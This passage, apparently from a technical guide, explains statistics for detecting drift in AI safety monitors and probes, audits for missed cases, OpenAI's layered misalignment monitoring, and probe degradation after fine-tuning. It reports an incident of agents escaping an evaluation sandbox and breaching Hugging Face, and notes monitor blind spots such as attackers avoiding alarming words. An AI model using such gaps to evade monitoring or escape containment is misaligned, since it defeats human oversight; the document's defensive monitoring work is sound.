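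The K-S test does little better. D is 0.01, and with 10,000 scores in each window the limit at the 1% significance level is 0.023, so the test misses a doubling of the flag rate. Counting flags would have detected it, because the count rises from 100 to 200, a difference of nearly six standard errors. The K-S test is less sensitive because it uses the largest gap anywhere between the two distributions, so its limit has to allow for the larger random gaps in the middle.

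Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an alternative, an effect size averaged over the bands, but it has the same problem. They weight each band by its baseline share, so the flagged band gets a weight of 1%, and the result here is 0.004 against a suggested limit of 0.1. They also discuss the largest relative change in any band, |p − q| / q, which suits a monitor better. For the flagged band it is 1.0, or 100%. They warn that this measure reacts strongly to small groups, but the small group above the threshold is the one the operator cares about. The window still has to contain enough flags to distinguish a real change from sampling error.

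Counting requests that score above a second, lower boundary is also useful, such as the score that 5% of baseline requests exceeded. Requests from a new kind of attack that the probe only partly detects may score between the two boundaries, which would leave the flag rate unchanged.

### Comparing activations

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole activations. It begins with a measure of similarity between two activations a and b, called a kernel. The usual choice is

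k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The operator chooses σ, the distance over which similarity fades. With x standing for baseline activations and y for live ones,

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The result is near zero when live activations are as similar to baseline activations as each group is to itself.

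Take σ = 1, baseline activations (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and live activations (3, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Within each group, an activation has similarity 1 with itself and exp(−0.5) = 0.607 with the other, for a mean of 0.803. Between the groups, two pairs have similarity 0.607 and two have exp(−1) = 0.368, for a mean of 0.487. So

MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.487 = 0.632

The probe's scores are 4 and 2 in both groups, so neither the PSI nor K-S would register any difference.

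To judge whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, the operator pools the two groups, splits them at random many times and recomputes the MMD for each split. If only 1% of random splits give a value at least as high as the original, the result is significant at the 1% level. Four activations are far too few for this test; Singh used 2,000 baseline records.

MMD can miss a change confined to one direction. Singh raised the ages in the census data by 5 to 20 years and left the other columns alone. K-S detected the change on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default settings detected it on almost none. The problem could be worse for activations, which have thousands of coordinates. If each of 3,584 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared distance between two activations is 7,168. Shifting one coordinate by a full standard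 deviation raises the average squared distance between baseline and live activations to only 7,169. If the probe relies on that coordinate alone, its scores also shift by a full standard deviation. MMD can therefore supplement statistics on scores but cannot replace them.

### Small shifts that persist

The tests so far treat each window separately, so a small change may never be large enough in any one window to cause an alarm. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence across windows. For each window, the operator calculates y, the number of standard deviations by which a statistic exceeds its baseline mean, and updates a running total:

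C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k returns the total to zero while the statistic stays near its baseline. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, the best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A second total detects falls by using −y in place of y.

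Suppose a monitor flags 1.0% of requests in windows of 10,000. If requests are independent, the standard deviation of the flag rate is about 0.1 percentage points. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, seven windows might give:

| Window | Flag rate | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.95% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.14% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.21% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.08% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.19% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
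| 7 | 1.16% | 1.6 | 5.3 |

The seventh window triggers an alarm, although no single window was three standard deviations above the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives the average number of windows before an alarm for charts that look for shifts in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Alarm at three standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
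|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so operators often run both charts together, according to the chapter. With hourly windows, one false alarm every 465 windows is one about every 19 days for each statistic.

These figures assume that the operator knows the true baseline. If the estimate is off by half a standard deviation, the error affects the chart like a real shift and causes a false alarm after about 38 windows. A baseline from a single window will often be that far off, while one averaged over a hundred comparable windows has an error of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The operator should also estimate the standard deviation from real windows, because daily and weekly cycles and similar requests from the same users add to the variation.

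Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a chart of this kind on Llama-Guard-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that classifies exchanges as safe or unsafe. They fitted probes to its activations to estimate the chance that each verdict was wrong. They counted the verdicts with an estimated chance above 50% and those with one above 5%, and accumulated the evidence for a rise in either count. The 5% threshold provided most of the sensitivity. Counting blocked exchanges would not have detected attacks that the classifier passed as safe, because those leave the block count unchanged.

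In 100 simulated streams, the share of exchanges from a new category of harm rose steadily from 0 to 30%. The chart and a K-S test on the scores both detected the change in all 100, the chart at a median share of 11.5% and K-S at 13.4%. On 90 streams with no change, the chart gave 14 false alarms and K-S gave none. The simple K-S test did nearly as well as the specialised chart. However, both needed a large share of exchanges from the new category, and the experiment doesn't show whether either would detect a share that stayed at 1%.

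### Large samples

With 100,000 scores in each of two windows, the K-S test is significant at the 1% level for any gap between the cumulative distributions above 1.63 × √(2/100,000), or about 0.007. Whether such a gap matters depends on where it is. At the threshold, it could mean that the flag rate rose from 1% to 1.7%, but in the middle of the distribution it means 0.7% of requests crossed a score on which nobody acts.

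Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men in a sample of 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The K-S test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 670 tries. They treat the original 50% as exact. If that figure also came from a sample of 100,000, the p-value would be about 2.5%. The change would still be significant at the usual 5% level, though hardly any lender would care about it.

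A larger window lets the test detect smaller changes, including some too small to matter. The operator should decide in advance what size of change deserves a response, such as a 20% rise in flags, and investigate only changes that are statistically significant and at least that large.

### Thousands of features

An operator who tests the firing rates of 16,384 SAE features at the 1% level should expect about 164 false alarms in every window, even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A feature is then flagged only if its p-value is below 0.01 / 16,384, or about 0.0000006. Even one false alarm becomes unlikely, but the test also misses moderate changes.

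Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in the census experiment. But the counts in the paper's appendix are the same with and without the correction, so they give no evidence that it had an effect.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features the operator investigates. The standard procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

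1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a tolerable share of false discoveries, q, and find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q / m.
3. Investigate the features ranked 1 to i.

With m = 16,384 and q = 10%, the limit is 0.000006 at rank 1 and 0.000305 at rank 50. If the fiftieth-smallest p-value is 0.0002 and every larger one is above its limit, the operator investigates 50 features and should expect about five or fewer to be false discoveries. A changed firing rate is harder to interpret, since one feature may not correspond to one stable concept.

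If nothing has changed, every discovery is false, so q is the chance of making any discovery. With q at 10% and hourly windows, that still means false alarms in two or three windows a day. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and features that tend to replace one another may violate this assumption. A version that holds under any form of dependence divides q by about 10.3 for this many features.

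The test must also be able to produce small enough p-values. With 100 random splits, the p-value cannot be much below 1%, so no feature could meet the limit at rank 1, however much it had changed. Meeting that limit would take more than 160,000 splits per feature. For firing rates, a formula for comparing two proportions is more practical, with an exact version for features that fire only a few times per window.

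### Window size and the null distribution

To set an alarm limit, the operator needs the null distribution, which is the range of values a statistic takes when nothing has changed. The comparisons used to build it must have the same sample sizes as those in production.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a drift monitor for AI agents that turns each agent's written reasoning into a vector of 128 numbers. It compares the average of 500 vectors from validation with the average of the latest 100 from production. A common way to set the limit on the distance between these averages is to split the 500 validation vectors into two halves of 250 and measure how far apart the halves' averages are. The paper reports that a limit set this way, meant to give 5% false alarms, gave about 90%.

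The random difference between two averages has a variance proportional to 1/n + 1/m:

- two halves of 250: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- 500 against 100: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The production statistic is therefore 1.5 times as large on average, even without drift. In 128 dimensions, the random variations largely cancel out, so the statistic's standard deviation is only about 13% of its mean. The 5% limit from the halves is about 0.0097 on this scale, which is below the production average of 0.012, so the false-alarm rate is slightly above 90% by a rough calculation.

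That supports the reported figure for this simulation, but the simulation used artificial vectors and no language model, and it had only three unchanged agents of the relevant type. Narayanan and Nagaraj's abstract also gives the 90% as a share of agents, while their main text gives it as a share of the time. Real activations usually vary along far fewer independent directions than these vectors, so the same mistake would probably cause fewer false alarms. An operator considering this design should test it on unchanged traffic first.

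The alarm limit can be set by repeating the production comparison on reference data, using samples of the same sizes as in production. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw two samples, of 500 and 100 vectors, with replacement from the validation data. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the limit at the 95th percentile of the results. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, uses the same percentile but calculates the statistic on whole windows held back for calibration. Whole windows are safer for live traffic because they preserve the clusters and daily cycles that random draws break up. With either method, a 95th-percentile limit gives false alarms in 5% of unchanged windows, which is about one a day per statistic if the windows are hourly.

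Sandoval and Topcu's experiment contains another example of a poor null. One monitor they tried counts low-confidence verdicts, which made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of later traffic, with no drift in either. The monitor gave a false alarm on all 90 unchanged streams. The streams came from the same underlying data, so all 90 false alarms may stem from one poor baseline.

Window size also determines which attacks the operator can find. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the share of drafted tokens that a model accepts, rather than its activations. Many services use a small model to draft tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects. A hidden trigger that changes the main model's behaviour also changes the share it accepts. The tests used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Averaging over W requests reduces the noise by a factor of √W, but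 one triggered request in the window then contributes only 1/W of the average.

For triggers spread at random through the traffic, a window of W requests is useful only if W times the trigger rate is at least 1. At a rate of 5%, the team needed windows of about 100 requests, and at 1% even windows of 200 gave weak results. A short burst is easier to find with a small window. Since an operator rarely knows the pattern in advance, the team recommends using several sizes at once, such as 1, 10 and 100 requests. Each extra size adds its own false alarms, so the alarm limits must be stricter.

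A baseline has to cover harmless variation between types of task. In the same study, the mean acceptance rate with no trigger present ranged from 0.68 on news summaries to 0.83 on school mathematics problems, so a service that gained many mathematics users would appear to drift. Within each type of task, the signal still separated triggered from ordinary requests well, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, so resetting the threshold for the new mix of traffic would be useful.

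### Separating a change in traffic from a change in the model

Even a reliable alarm on live traffic does not identify the cause of the drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, makes this point about drift detection in general. The operator of a feature-based monitor can narrow down the cause by rescoring the reference set on the live system, since a change in traffic cannot alter those scores.

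Suppose the live flag rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.8%. The reference set contains 2,000 benign prompts, and the monitor flagged 20 of them at launch.

In the first case, the monitor flags the same 20 prompts, and no score has moved by more than 0.02, which is about how much scores differed between two runs at launch, so the traffic has changed. The operator breaks the flags down by customer, language and prompt length, and finds that a new customer, a security-training company, sends 2% of requests. The monitor flags 41% of that company's requests, which accounts for the increase, since 0.98 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 41% is 1.8%. Somebody still has to read a sample of these requests to find out whether they are harmful.

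In the second case, the monitor flags 37 of the 2,000 prompts. Nineteen scores have risen past the threshold, two have fallen below it, and the average is up by 0.30. The model or the serving setup has changed, so the operator checks the release log. If the old weights are still available, the operator can run them on the new serving software to see which one caused the shift.

Comparing each prompt with its own earlier score makes this check very sensitive. If the changes across 2,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their mean is 0.4 / √2,000, or 0.009. With two separate samples of 2,000 prompts, and scores that have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference in means would be 0.047, about five times as large.

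Traffic and the model can also change at the same time. To measure how much each contributes to drift, the operator needs a saved sample of recent live requests, if privacy rules allow it. Suppose the old model flagged 1.0% of last week's requests, the new model flags 1.5% of those same requests, and the new model flags 1.8% of this week's. The model change accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the rise, and the traffic change accounts for 0.3. The reference set alone may not give this split, because it can include curated prompts that the model change affects differently from live requests.

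Reference scores can stay stable even when the model has changed. An English-only reference set may not reveal a change that affects Japanese prompts. If the operator has updated only some servers, the test prompts may all go to the others, so each server group needs its own run. A monitor that scores the model's answers needs stored answers as well as stored prompts, because an updated model will write different text, and scores on that text would reflect both the new wording and the new activations.

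Recomputed scores will rarely match the originals exactly. When Sandoval and Topcu extracted Llama-Guard-3's activations a second time, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99996 with the old ones, which corresponds to an angle of about half a degree.

After a confirmed model change, the old baselines for live scores, firing rates and activation distances no longer describe normal behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after every update of its underlying model until it passes validation again with a new baseline and alarm limit. A less drastic option is to run the old and new models side by side on the same traffic before the switch, so that the new baselines are ready by then.

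## Measuring errors in live traffic

To count a monitor's errors, somebody has to label sessions as harmful or benign. A session is one complete exchange between the model and a user, or one complete run of an AI agent. Labeling can start with flagged sessions, because reviewers already read many of them. Those labels give the monitor's precision, the share of flags that are right. Measuring recall, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, also requires labels for sessions that score below the threshold, and those never reach a reviewer.

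### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has an FPR of 1%. The table compares a normal day with one after recall has fallen from 90% to 70%.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Benign sessions flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 10,069 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 0.7% |
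| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 30 |

More than 99% of the flags are wrong even on the normal day, because a 1% FPR on 999,900 benign sessions produces about 10,000 false flags, compared with 90 correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%.

When recall falls, the number of missed cases triples, but the total number of flags drops by only 20, which is less than the random day-to-day variation of about 100. An operator who reviewed all 10,000 flags would see confirmed cases fall from 90 to 70, but that could also happen if fewer people tried to misuse the service.

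Precision also depends heavily on where the operator measures it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's check without doing the task as intended. The company tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has 98.9% precision when half of all sessions are positive, but 0.9% when one session in 10,000 is.

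### What a random audit adds

To find missed cases, the operator can send a random share of unflagged sessions to review. With a 5% audit, each missed case that the reviewer finds represents about 20 in the traffic, which gives an estimate of recall:

recall ≈ confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + missed cases found / 0.05)

In an average week at 90% recall, the monitor flags 630 harmful sessions and the audit finds 3.5 of the 70 that the monitor missed. The recall estimate is then 630 / (630 + 70), or 90%. At 70% recall, the audit finds 10.5 missed sessions a week.

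The audit also helps distinguish a weaker monitor from a rise in attacks when combined with the number of confirmed flags. The audit finds 10.5 missed cases a week whether recall falls from 90% to 70% or harmful sessions triple while recall stays at 90%. Confirmed flags drop to 490 in the first case and rise to 1,890 in the second.

One week's estimate is very uncertain because it depends on few cases. If the audit finds three, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so recall could be from 78% to 98%. After four weeks and 14 cases, the interval for recall narrows to between 84% and 94%. These intervals assume that reviewers have also checked all the flags, about 70,000 a week. If they check only a sample, the number of confirmed flags is an estimate too, and the intervals get wider.

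The audit covers about 49,500 sessions a day, or 346,000 a week, and only one in 99,000 contains a missed case. Few operators could pay people to read that many sessions, so a language model has to do most of the reviewing.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI uses a random audit of this kind to monitor its own models for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the post, describes what each layer does:

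| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | activation probes | the model's internal activations |
| 1 | a language model acting as reviewer | the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | two investigating agents, one for security and one for alignment | the agent's full history; they can also run code in an isolated environment |
| 3 | an automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | the transcript alongside network logs and other system records |

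OpenAI tunes the probes for high recall and accepts more false alarms. The reviewer receives everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't. According to Diario TI, OpenAI added the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The cascade that Google's researchers tested on Gemini had no such sample, so the probe alone cleared every low-scoring prompt.

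The audit does not cover all of OpenAI's traffic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026) reports that the company's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Those cases have no probe decision to audit, so the operator has to measure the reviewer's misses some other way.

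OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, according to Diario TI, so outsiders can't calculate the recall of the probes or of the whole system. The post describes a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own reconstruction of one incident that its engineers already knew about.

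The original incident began in internal evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so an audit of monitored traffic could not have included those sessions, however large its random sample. An operator therefore needs to compare the list of monitored sessions with a separate record of everything the model ran, such as the computing cluster's logs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitoring covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments in which models use tools.

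False alarms limit what OpenAI can do with an alert. Only alerts from its frontier training runs can page staff at night. For most other traffic, the system pages people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. If later layers wrongly passed on 1% of the 9,999 false flags in the earlier calculation, staff would still receive about 100 false alarms a day.

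### How long a confident alarm takes

Suppose the operator wants an alarm when recall falls from 90% to 70%, which raises the expected number of missed cases in the audit from 3.5 to 10.5 a week. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, an alarm set at nine or more cases a week has a 1% chance of going off in a given week if recall is still 90%, and a 72% chance if it has fallen to 70%. Counting over two weeks and setting the alarm at 15 or more cases raises the chance of detection to 93% and keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%.

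An operator who repeats the one-week test every week for a year has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by controlling the risk across all the checks together. At 90% recall the audit finds an average of 0.5 missed cases a day, and at 70% it finds 1.5. If the audit finds x cases on one day, that result is

(1.5 / 0.5)ˣ × exp(−(1.5 − 0.5)) = 3ˣ / e

times as likely under the lower recall as under the higher one. The operator starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by this ratio every day and raises an alarm when it reaches 100. A week might go like this:

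| Day | Missed cases found | Ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.31 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.93 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.10 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.31 | 49 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.31 | 162 |

If recall is still 90%, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if the operator checks it every day for years. If recall is 70% from the first day, the alarm goes off after about nine days on average.

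Recall may fall long after the test begins. The total usually shrinks while the monitor works normally, and after a month it would be so close to zero that a drop in recall could take several weeks to trigger an alarm. Resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this delay and turns the test into a form of the CUSUM chart. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 100 days between false alarms. Raising the limit from 100 to 365 extends that average to at least a year and delays detection by about two days.

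Smaller drops take much longer to detect. If recall falls from 90% to 85%, the audit finds an average of 5.25 missed cases a week instead of 3.5, and a test designed to detect that change takes about three months. Doubling the audit to 10% of unflagged traffic would roughly halve the time.

The test relies on an accurate baseline, which takes time to establish. After 13 weeks the audit will have found about 45 missed cases, but their expected number will still be uncertain by about 15%. The cases also have to be independent. A single user who repeats the same request 20 times could trigger an alarm alone, so counting users may be better than counting sessions. More attacks would also raise the count, so the operator should compare it with confirmed flags before concluding that the monitor has become worse.

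### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the audit's reviewer makes no errors. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of the harmful sessions it reads and wrongly reports 0.1% of the benign ones. A 0.1% false positive rate is excellent for most purposes, but over 346,000 sessions a week the reviewer would produce about 346 false reports, alongside 2.8 reports of real missed cases.

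If the monitor's recall falls to 70%, the weekly total rises from about 349 reports to 355. Random variation alone moves the total by about 19, so the operator would need almost three years of data to have a 90% chance of noticing the change with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

A standard formula corrects for known reviewer error:

true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the reviewer's FPR and r is its recall. The correction works well for common events, but for rare ones it is sensitive to small errors in f. If the operator believes that f is 0.101% when it is 0.1%, the formula gives a negative number of missed cases.

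Having people check every report works much better. They would read about 50 sessions a day and remove the false reports, leaving 2.8 real cases in a normal week and 8.4 a week after the fall in recall. The sequential test would then take about 11 days. OpenAI's investigating agents do a similar job automatically, though they can also make mistakes.

People who check the reports won't see the cases the reviewer missed. The reviewer may tend to miss the same sessions as the probe, for instance if both rely on alarming words and an attacker avoids them. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the cases that the probe missed, the audit finds 1.4 a week. The operator would then estimate the monitor's recall at about 96%, when it is 90%.

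The reviewer can also change. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI compared different models as monitors, those based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from a prompt optimised for Sol. If an operator replaced a weaker reviewer with a stronger one, the audit would find more missed cases, and the probe would seem worse even though it hadn't changed. To avoid this misreading, the operator can run both reviewers on the same sessions for a few weeks and measure the difference.

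To estimate the reviewer's recall, the operator has to give it sessions already known to be harmful. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Recall on staged misbehaviour is only a rough guide to recall on real misbehaviour, because the tests may not match live traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases.

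Privacy rules can make these checks harder. According to Diario TI, the version of the system that monitors outside customers' use of OpenAI's most cyber-capable models does not routinely send cases to the company's human reviewers. OpenAI also honours its commitments not to retain some customers' data, which can limit the context available to the monitors. Without stored sessions and human labels, an operator can count an automated reviewer's reports but can't easily find out how often the reviewer is wrong.

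### Getting more from each label

A uniform sample consists mostly of sessions that look harmless. The operator can find more missed cases by auditing more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the top 1% of unflagged sessions by score, about 9,900 a day, contain six of the ten missed cases. With the same 49,500 reviews, the operator could read all of these and 4% of the rest, and would find about 6.2 missed cases a day instead of 0.5.

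The operator estimates the total by weighting each case by one over its chance of selection, so a case from the top group counts once and a case from the rest counts about 25 times. The estimate's variance is half that of the uniform audit. It is not lower because the four low-scoring cases still account for most of the uncertainty. Every session must also have some chance of selection, because a new kind of misbehaviour that the probe does not recognise could have very low scores, and an audit restricted to the top group would never find it.

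**Prediction-powered risk monitoring** combines a few human labels with many labels from a language model. The operator has the model label N sessions and people label a random n of them. Writing f for the model's label and y for the human one, each either 0 or 1, the estimated error rate is

(average of f over all N sessions) + (average of y − f over the n sessions)

The second average corrects the model's bias. For example, suppose the investigating agents pass on 10,000 sessions, and 30% of them are harmful. The model mislabels 5% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the benign ones, so its estimate is 32%. If people label 200 sessions at random, the correction will be about −2 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 points from the human labels alone. Without the model, the operator would need nearly 780 human labels to be as precise.

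If the model judges poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as people choose the sessions they label at random and label them correctly. To turn the estimate into an alarm, the operator calculates a lower confidence limit for the current error rate and an upper confidence limit for the error rate at launch, and raises the alarm when the current rate's lower limit exceeds the launch rate's upper limit. As with the sequential test, these limits must remain valid however often the operator checks them.

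This method is poorly suited to finding missed cases. In the audit, only one session in 99,000 is harmful, while a model with an FPR of 0.1% wrongly flags about one harmless session in 1,000. The differences y − f therefore have about 100 times the variance of y, and the combined estimate has a standard error about ten times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. Some versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they don't help, which avoids this loss of precision but brings almost no benefit. For rare cases, it is better to have people read every session the model flags as harmful, plus a random sample of the rest.

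If two monitors both run on all the traffic, comparing them also gives an estimate of recall. Suppose a language model finds 80 sessions that reviewers confirm are harmful, and the probe flagged 72 of those 80. The probe's recall would be about 72/80, or 90%. All of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic goes to a reviewer, so running the probes on it would allow this calculation without a random sample.

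The estimate is right only if the probe catches the cases the language model found at the same rate as the cases the language model missed. If both tend to catch the same obvious cases, the probe might catch 78 of the 80 cases the language model found, and its recall would appear to be 97.5%. Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, which is some evidence that the overlap is incomplete. The two kinds of monitor are therefore useful together, but their errors may still be correlated.

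Label-free warnings can help an operator decide when to review more sessions. One option is Sandoval and Topcu's regime-conditional verification, which charts doubtful verdicts. It needs labels to fit its error estimates but not to run afterwards. It assumes the estimates remain accurate when the traffic changes, and a classifier that is confidently wrong about a new attack would not trigger it. Its false alarms make it a poor basis for announcing that a monitor has failed, but they may be acceptable if each alarm only doubles the size of the audit for a few days.

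### One threshold for a whole session

A monitor that checks a session repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's reviewer checks the company's frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. It also reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If each check has an FPR of 1% and the errors are independent, 50 checks produce at least one false alarm in 39.5% of benign sessions. Errors within one session are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be many times 1%.

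A single calibrated threshold can control the rate for the whole session. The inputs are complete benign sessions, scored exactly as the live monitor would score them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the highest score that each benign session reaches at any check.
2. With n sessions and a false-alarm budget of α, calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the kth-highest of the recorded scores, and flag a live session as soon as any score exceeds it.

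With 999 sessions and a budget of 1%, k is 10. If a new benign session comes from the same population, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten and exceeding the threshold, regardless of how the scores within the session are related. As with a launch threshold, sampling error can make the actual rate somewhat higher or lower.

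The guarantee fails if live sessions stop resembling the calibration sessions. If agents begin to work for twice as long, each session gets more checks, so its maximum score is higher on average and false alarms rise even if no individual check has become less accurate. Adding a check every 30 minutes has the same effect. The operator has to recalibrate after changing the schedule of checks, and should track session length along with the scores.

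The threshold also doesn't guarantee anything about recall. The same procedure could limit missed cases if the threshold were set using the highest score from each harmful session. With 99 harmful sessions and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest of these scores, and the monitor would flag any session that reached it. But the 99 sessions have to be a fair sample of the harmful sessions in live traffic, including those the monitor misses. A 5% audit that finds 3.5 missed cases a week would take more than six months to find 99.

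## Checking a frozen probe after a model update

A model update can change a monitor's error rates immediately, while an audit of live traffic may take weeks to detect the change. An operator with stored prompts can detect it before the release by running them through the new model and applying the old probe to the new activations. Two papers from 2026 did this for many updates of open models. One mainly measured how well frozen probes still rank prompts, and the other how many prompts they flag at their old thresholds.

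### How often an update makes a probe stale

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and XSTest prompts that are unsafe, not just unsafe-sounding (the "refusal-compliance" monitor). Each probe read the last prompt token at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsamples.

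Duan then froze the probes and applied them to versions of the two models updated in twelve ways. A "cell" in the table is one combination of model, property, update, layer and probe version, and there were 2,520 cells.

| Update | What it does to the model | Cells | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five formats | represents the weights, and in two formats also the activations, with fewer bits | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
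| LoRA, three adapters | trains a small add-on (an adapter) and leaves the original weights alone | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA, the same three | adds the trained adapter into the original weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA, one adapter | quantises the model to 4 bits, then trains an adapter on top | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. In these tests B had 16 columns and A had 16 rows. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows, training then adjusts about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Duan suggests that even this small add-on does more damage than quantisation because quantisation methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning is not.

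The LoRA and merged LoRA results are almost identical, and nearly the same cells failed in both. The damage therefore comes from the new weights, whether or not the operator merges the adapter into the model. QLoRA looks worst, but its only adapter came from safety training, while the LoRA figures average over adapters for general instructions, safety and removal of personal data. Part of the gap could come from that difference in training data.

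The four properties differed much more than the table suggests. A third of all cells were quantisations, which produced only 16 large drops in total, so the counts also give a narrow range for the share among fine-tuned models:

| Property | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuned models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% |
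| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 28–31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% |

Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probes did so badly: they detect a narrow feature of the text, which training may displace more easily than a broad concept, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically retrained how the model handles personal data. But the order of the rows also matches the starting AUROC, and the same proportional loss of separation between classes lowers a weak probe's AUROC more. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, losing a quarter of the distance between them lowers an AUROC of 0.993 by 0.026 and an AUROC of 0.848 by 0.068, and only the second would count as a large drop.

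A property may be stable on one benchmark but not on another. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Averaged over layers, the AUROC of ordinary linear probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098, far more than for most of the refusal-compliance probes in the other study. Quantisation lowered AUROC by at most 0.003 on the 7B model, but by up to 0.036 on the 3B model, mostly at one layer. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

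### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

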